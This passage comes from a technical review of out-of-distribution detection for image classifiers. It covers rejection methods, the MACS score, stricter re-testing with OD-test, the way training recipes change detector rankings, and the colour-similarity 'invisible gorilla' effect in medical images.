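For large image classifiers, the formula gives no useful number. If a family of networks can fit any labeling of its n training pictures, then d is at least n and the bound exceeds 100%. Rejectron also requires finding the best classifier in the family at each round, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. The theorem therefore shows that access to the unlabeled test batch makes it possible in principle to learn to reject arbitrary inputs, but it provides no guarantee for any of the networks discussed here.

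A second version, URejectron, looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs and disagree on many test inputs. Because it uses no labels, it can work alongside any separately trained classifier, including one with many classes. It may reject more inputs than necessary. Goldwasser and colleagues tried its simplest form on handwritten letters. In one test, an adversary repeated letters that the classifier got wrong. In another, the test inputs included capitals, while the training inputs were all lower-case. They report high accuracy and say that most of the rejected inputs were the adversary's letters or the capitals.

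### One score for unfamiliar inputs, attacks and mistakes

An operator usually cannot know in advance whether a bad input will be an unknown object, a picture altered by an attacker or an ordinary picture that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) propose a single score for all three. Their method, MACS, works with an already trained classifier and checks whether its layers support the answer it gives.

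MACS compresses the input to each of several layers into a short vector, keeping the directions that most affect the layer's output. It sorts the vectors of the training pictures into clusters and records which classes each cluster tends to contain. For a new picture, it estimates the class probabilities at each layer from the picture's position among the clusters. Together, these estimates form a map of how the decision develops through the network, and the score measures how well this map matches the typical map for the predicted class. A picture that resembles ships in the early layers but that the network finally classifies as a frog should get a low score.

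Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on VGG16, a convolutional network, and on ViT-B/16. They report better results than earlier methods on all three tasks, with much less computation. For the comparison, they fitted the Mahalanobis detector's layer weights once on bad inputs from the dataset used in the test and once on bad inputs from a different dataset. They consider only the second setup realistic.

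A mismatch between layers is a plausible sign of all three problems, but an attacker who knows how the score is computed can try to remove the mismatch. The attacker would look for a change to the input that alters the final label and also moves the intermediate layers towards the typical map of the wrong class. This is harder than changing the label alone, and measuring how much harder requires attacking the score itself.

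## 2018 to 2026: re-testing the detectors

Most detectors have a threshold and other settings, which many designers chose using unfamiliar images. If those images resemble the ones in the test, a good result is a poor guide to how the detector will handle inputs that nobody foresaw. From 2018, several groups re-tested existing detectors under stricter conditions. Some used different unfamiliar images for tuning and testing, while others changed how the classifier was trained or the colour of a small mark on a picture. Each time, some detectors that had looked reliable did much worse.

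### Tuning on one set and testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets, which they call OD-test:

1. Train the classifier, or whatever model the detector needs, on the known images.
2. Choose the threshold and other settings that best separate held-out known images from a first set of outliers.
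3. Measure accuracy on new known images and a second set of outliers, weighted equally so that guessing scores 50%.

One re-test used seven image collections, from MNIST, with 784 values per image, to STL10, with 27,648, and added uniform and Gaussian noise as outliers. It tested each detector on all 308 combinations of known images, a first set of outliers and a second set, and averaged the results.

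Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the threshold. For example, a detector might give four known images confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four noise images confidences of 0.50 or less. A threshold of 0.55 separates the two groups. If four photographs of unknown objects then score 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the same threshold accepts all of them, and accuracy on the known images and unknown objects is 50%. The AUROC is still 0.75, because three of the four known images score higher than every unknown object. A threshold of 0.87 would have classified 7 of the 8 correctly, but someone tuning the detector on noise would not have chosen it, because it rejects the known image that scored 0.60.

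Tests with only two datasets gave more optimistic results than OD-test. The risk of overoptimism is greatest for a network trained to separate the known images from one set of outliers, since it can learn a difference specific to those two sets. On small images, Shafaei and colleagues found that simple methods, such as measuring the distance to the nearest training pictures, worked as well as detectors designed for deep networks. On larger and more realistic images, the accuracy of the existing methods fell quickly towards 50%.

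These averages combine easy outliers with hard ones, so a low average doesn't mean a detector failed on everything. The test also predates outlier exposure. Shafaei and colleagues doubted that a reject class could work on large images, because it would need a very varied set of examples and a much more complex network. Hendrycks and colleagues' later success with a Tiny ImageNet classifier suggests that Shafaei and colleagues were too pessimistic about photographs.

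Their other objection has held up better. They asked whether a "none" class should cover every other possible image or only natural ones. The outliers used to train the Tiny ImageNet classifier were all natural images, and its confidence was still unreliable for detecting noise.

### One architecture, 56 ways to train it

A detector that computes its score from a finished classifier also depends on how that classifier was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured this dependence with 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The networks differed in training choices such as how the images were altered and whether adversarial training was used. None had been trained to reject unfamiliar images.

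Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 detection scores to each network, using the shared benchmark software OpenOOD. The unfamiliar images came from eight test sets in four groups:

| Group | Test images |
|---|---|
| Near | SSB-Hard and NINCO, whose objects resemble ImageNet's |
| Far | Plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, and OpenImage-O |
| Extreme | Handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing |
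| Synthetic | Artificial images that probe particular weaknesses, such as the response to a sensor failure |

NINCO and the synthetic images both come from *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023).

Krumpl and colleagues examined many researchers' assumption that more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting unfamiliar images. They found some support for it among networks with accuracy up to 76.19%, that of the original ResNet-50, where the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Most of the networks in that range had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. Above 76.19%, the correlation was −0.08. They describe this as a decline, but with a correlation that small, accuracy is almost useless for predicting how well a network detects unfamiliar images.

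The differences between individual recipes were much larger. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all 21 scores and all eight test sets. AugMix trains on mixtures of distorted copies of a picture, MixUp on blends of two pictures and their labels, and CutMix on pictures with a patch from another picture pasted in. A1 and A1h are recipes from the timm software library. TorchVision 2 combines MixUp and CutMix with other techniques.

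| Training recipe | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| A1 | 80.14% | 84.65% |
| A1h | 80.15% | 75.69% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

A1 and A1h are almost equally accurate, but their average AUROC differs by nine points, and the most accurate network in the table is the worst at detection.

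Calibration did not predict detection well either. Across all the networks, the correlation between expected calibration error and AUROC was only −0.17, and the adversarially trained networks accounted for most of it. Cheon and Paik judged their noise pretraining mainly by calibration, so its calibration gains are weak evidence that it would also help with rejection.

### A score can depend on one kind of network

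Krumpl and colleagues examined the features that feed the last layer to find out why some training recipes did so badly. MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 narrowed the range of these features, and TorchVision 2 also increased the share of features close to zero more than a hundredfold.

This is a problem for ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large features before computing a score. ReAct relies on unfamiliar images producing a different pattern of large features from known ones. The next table compares the FPR95 of ReAct with that of a threshold on the largest logit, using iNaturalist pictures as the unfamiliar images.

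| Training recipe | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52% | 88.55% |

On the original network, ReAct accepted about half as many unfamiliar images as the simpler score, but on the TorchVision 2 network it accepted more. Whether ReAct appears to be the better detector therefore depends on which network is tested. Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors' settings for each network, so outdated settings do not explain the reversal. They tuned on a validation set that included unfamiliar images, so someone without such images might get worse results.

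They also estimated how much of the variance in AUROC each factor explained. The group of test images accounted for 34%. The particular combination of recipe and score accounted for 21%, compared with 10% for the recipe alone and 7% for the score alone. When they left out the near images, on which most detectors do badly, the combination's share rose to about a third. The ranking of detectors on one network is therefore a poor predictor of their ranking on another.

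SCALE, which rescales the features, had the best average rank over the 56 networks. But like ReAct, it did nearly its best on the original ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to test new detectors, and its results on the other networks varied a lot. GRAM, which compares feature statistics from early and late layers with those of the training images, was more consistent. Its average AUROC over the 56 networks was only 1.7 points below its AUROC on the original ResNet-50.

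These results all come from one convolutional architecture. In a smaller test on four vision transformers, higher accuracy again did not bring better detection, and scores like ReAct again did much worse than distance-based scores. Krumpl and colleagues see this as support for a suspicion raised in OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 version of the benchmark, that researchers have unintentionally tuned their detectors to convolutional networks.

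### Why simple images can be harder than they look

Near images were the hardest for most detectors. Surprisingly, results often varied more across the 56 networks on the extreme and synthetic images than on the near ones. The same score could work very well on handwritten digits with one network and poorly with another. A detector that can tell one kind of animal from another therefore won't necessarily reject a simple artificial image.

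Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the cause is which layers the detectors use. A photograph and a simple artificial image differ most obviously in low-level properties, such as how similar neighbouring pixels are, and the early layers respond to these. Training does not encourage the later layers to preserve such differences unless they help to tell the known classes apart. An image of static may therefore produce much the same last-layer features as a photograph. Most of the 21 scores use only the last layer's features or its outputs, so they cannot recover information that earlier layers have discarded.

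New kinds of animal, by contrast, have the same low-level properties as the known animals, so early layers are of little use and a detector needs the finer features of later layers. A score can therefore work well on one kind of input and badly on the other.

GRAM's consistency on the extreme and synthetic images fits this explanation, because GRAM also uses the early layers. This doesn't prove the explanation, since GRAM differs from the other scores in more than the layers it uses. A direct test would be to apply the same score to each layer of the networks that fail, and check whether the early layers do better on simple images.

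Liang and colleagues had found that a confidence threshold could reject nearly all Gaussian noise on one network and almost none on another, but those networks were trained on different numbers of classes. Krumpl and colleagues kept the classes and the architecture the same, so their results show that the training recipe alone can make a large difference to detection on simple images. Anyone who changes the recipe should therefore test the detector on noise again, even if it passed before.

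### Ink on a photograph of skin

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions, using about 25,000 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested whether detectors would reject photographs that contained ink or a chart. Detection was usually better when the mark was similar in colour to the lesions. This is an exception to the assumption behind sorting test sets into near and far, which is that unfamiliar images become easier to detect as they become less like the known ones.

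They measured similarity as the distance between average colours:

d = √((R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²)

The average lesion had red, green and blue values of 176, 116 and 77. Red charts averaged 222, 52 and 57, a distance of 81 from the average lesion. Black charts were at a distance of 124. Anthony and colleagues counted charts at a distance below 90 as similar.

The effect takes its name from an experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

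Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors with 3,795 combinations of settings and averaged each result over 25 training runs. Scores that use features from inside the network lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the marks had a dissimilar colour, while scores based on the network's output or its last features lost 1.5 points. On charts of dissimilar colours, the best detector in the first group still had an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with 76.5% for the best in the second. The five methods that required special training lost an average of 6.5 points. Two of them, outlier exposure and a reject class, used CIFAR-10 pictures as negative examples, and these look nothing like ink on skin.

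Two further experiments make it less likely that some other difference between the pictures caused the effect. In one, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts without changing their texture or position, and most detectors again did worse on the dissimilar colours. In the other, they trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright. They added small squares covering 1% of the image and measured how well the Mahalanobis score detected them. Its AUROC was 6.3 points lower for very dark squares than for very bright ones. After they darkened the hearts in the training pictures and trained new classifiers, the pattern reversed, and AUROC was 4.3 points lower for bright squares than for dark ones.

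The X-ray experiment is the best evidence for the effect because it changed only the region that the classifier had to learn. With the Mahalanobis score, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. This is the most striking figure, but it is less reliable because the collection contained only 22 photographs with red ink alone. Repeating the training 25 times shows how much the network varies, but it doesn't make up for the small number of photographs.

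The industrial tests are weaker still. The metal nut test used eight pictures with blue ink and eight with black. Blue counted as similar to the colour of the metal, at a distance of 40.9, and black as dissimilar, at 45.1. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 71.0% for blue and 36.9% for black. Such a small difference in colour distance seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in AUROC.

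Anthony and colleagues also chose the best settings separately for each kind of mark, using the marks in the test. Shafaei and colleagues had warned against this, and the absolute figures are probably too optimistic as a result. The choice can also affect the comparison, because with features from some layers the Mahalanobis score detected red ink no better than purple or black.

### Removing the sensitivity to colour

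The likely mechanism is that the Mahalanobis score gives less weight to directions in which the features of known pictures vary a lot. If a change of colour moves the features mainly in those directions, even a very unusual colour adds little to the distance. Anthony and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each direction in feature space separated marks of similar colours from marks of dissimilar ones. Directions with more variance tended to separate them better (rank correlation 0.47).

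They then removed the five most colour-sensitive directions before computing the score. If the columns of U are these directions and F is the feature vector, the new features are:

F′ = (I − UUᵀ)F

For example, if the features are (3, 4) and the colour-sensitive direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Anthony and colleagues found the directions using charts and tested the method on ink, where it narrowed the gap between colours for several detectors. But finding the directions requires pictures of marks in both kinds of colour, so the method needs some examples of what it must detect.

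Varying the colours of the training pictures requires no such examples, but it worked less consistently. It narrowed the gap for some detectors and widened it for others. Strong variation also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

These findings concern small marks on otherwise familiar pictures, so they don't apply directly to an image made entirely of static. Anthony and colleagues left out charts that covered 10% or more of the picture because detectors found them easily, whatever their colour.

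### Unfamiliar or merely difficult?

Some researchers object that ink should not count as out-of-distribution. A marked photograph still shows a lesion with a correct diagnosis, so they think the classifier should learn to cope with the ink and a detector should reject only new classes. Anthony and colleagues reply that a mark can hide the evidence needed for a diagnosis, in which case a correct answer may be luck. In their tests, accuracy fell by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. These losses are a good reason to flag the photographs, but rejecting all of them would also discard many correct answers.

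A related criticism is that detectors only separate unfamiliar images from the known images that the classifier finds easy, rather than really recognising unfamiliar images. To test this, Krumpl and colleagues compared unfamiliar images separately with correctly classified and misclassified known images. They also measured how well each score separated the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes. The table gives the AUROC for three of the scores.

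| Score | Correct answers against mistakes | Correctly classified known images against unfamiliar images | Misclassified known images against unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

The criticism applies fairly well to confidence, which is good at finding mistakes but often gives a difficult known image a score as low as that of an unfamiliar one. The criticism does not apply to GRAM, whose score is unrelated to whether the classifier is right. On the original ResNet-50, all 21 scores distinguished unfamiliar images from known ones better than chance, even when the classifier had misclassified the known images.

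These figures also help to explain why accuracy once seemed so important. The overall AUROC is an average of the last two columns, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. For confidence and an accuracy of 76%, it is:

0.76 × 90.72% + 0.24 × 67.70% = 85.2%

If accuracy rose to 81% and the two figures stayed the same, the result would be 86.3%. The detector would seem to have improved by more than a point, even though it was no better at separating unfamiliar images from either group of known images.

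Confidence may suit an operator who wants to avoid wrong answers, because it also rejects difficult images of known classes. An operator looking for new kinds of object will prefer GRAM, but will need another method to catch misclassified images of known classes.

### How good could a detector be?

Shafaei and colleagues point out that a network's output on unfamiliar inputs can be arbitrarily bad without assumptions about the inputs. Two simple calculations, not taken from these papers, illustrate what this means for detectors.

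The first concerns overlap. If p_in and p_out are the densities of known and unfamiliar images, and a test contains equal numbers of both, no detector can have an accuracy above:

1 − ½ ∫ min(p_in(x), p_out(x)) dx

Suppose 20% of the supposedly unfamiliar test pictures actually show known objects and can't be distinguished from the known pictures. The integral is then 0.2, so the best possible accuracy is 90%. The best possible AUROC is also 90%, and the best FPR95 is 19%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of known pictures also accepts 95% of the mislabeled ones. Cleaning the test set would remove this limit, but it wouldn't help if the classes themselves look alike.

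For the second calculation, suppose that 10% of pictures from the known classes show kinds so rare that none appeared in training, such as unusual breeds of dog. A detector that rejects everything unlike its training pictures will reject that 10%. One that accepts unusual dogs may also accept wolves, because the training pictures alone don't show which animals belong to the known class. If some source sends only wolves, that detector could be wrong every time.

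Neither calculation rules out a useful detector, because real inputs are not always the worst possible ones. Shafaei and colleagues average over many sources for this reason. Goldwasser and colleagues get a guarantee by giving the learner the whole batch of test inputs, so that a sudden increase in wolves would be noticeable. Anthony and colleagues define what counts as unfamiliar separately for each experiment, since a boundary fixed in advance "would presuppose a perfect OOD detector".
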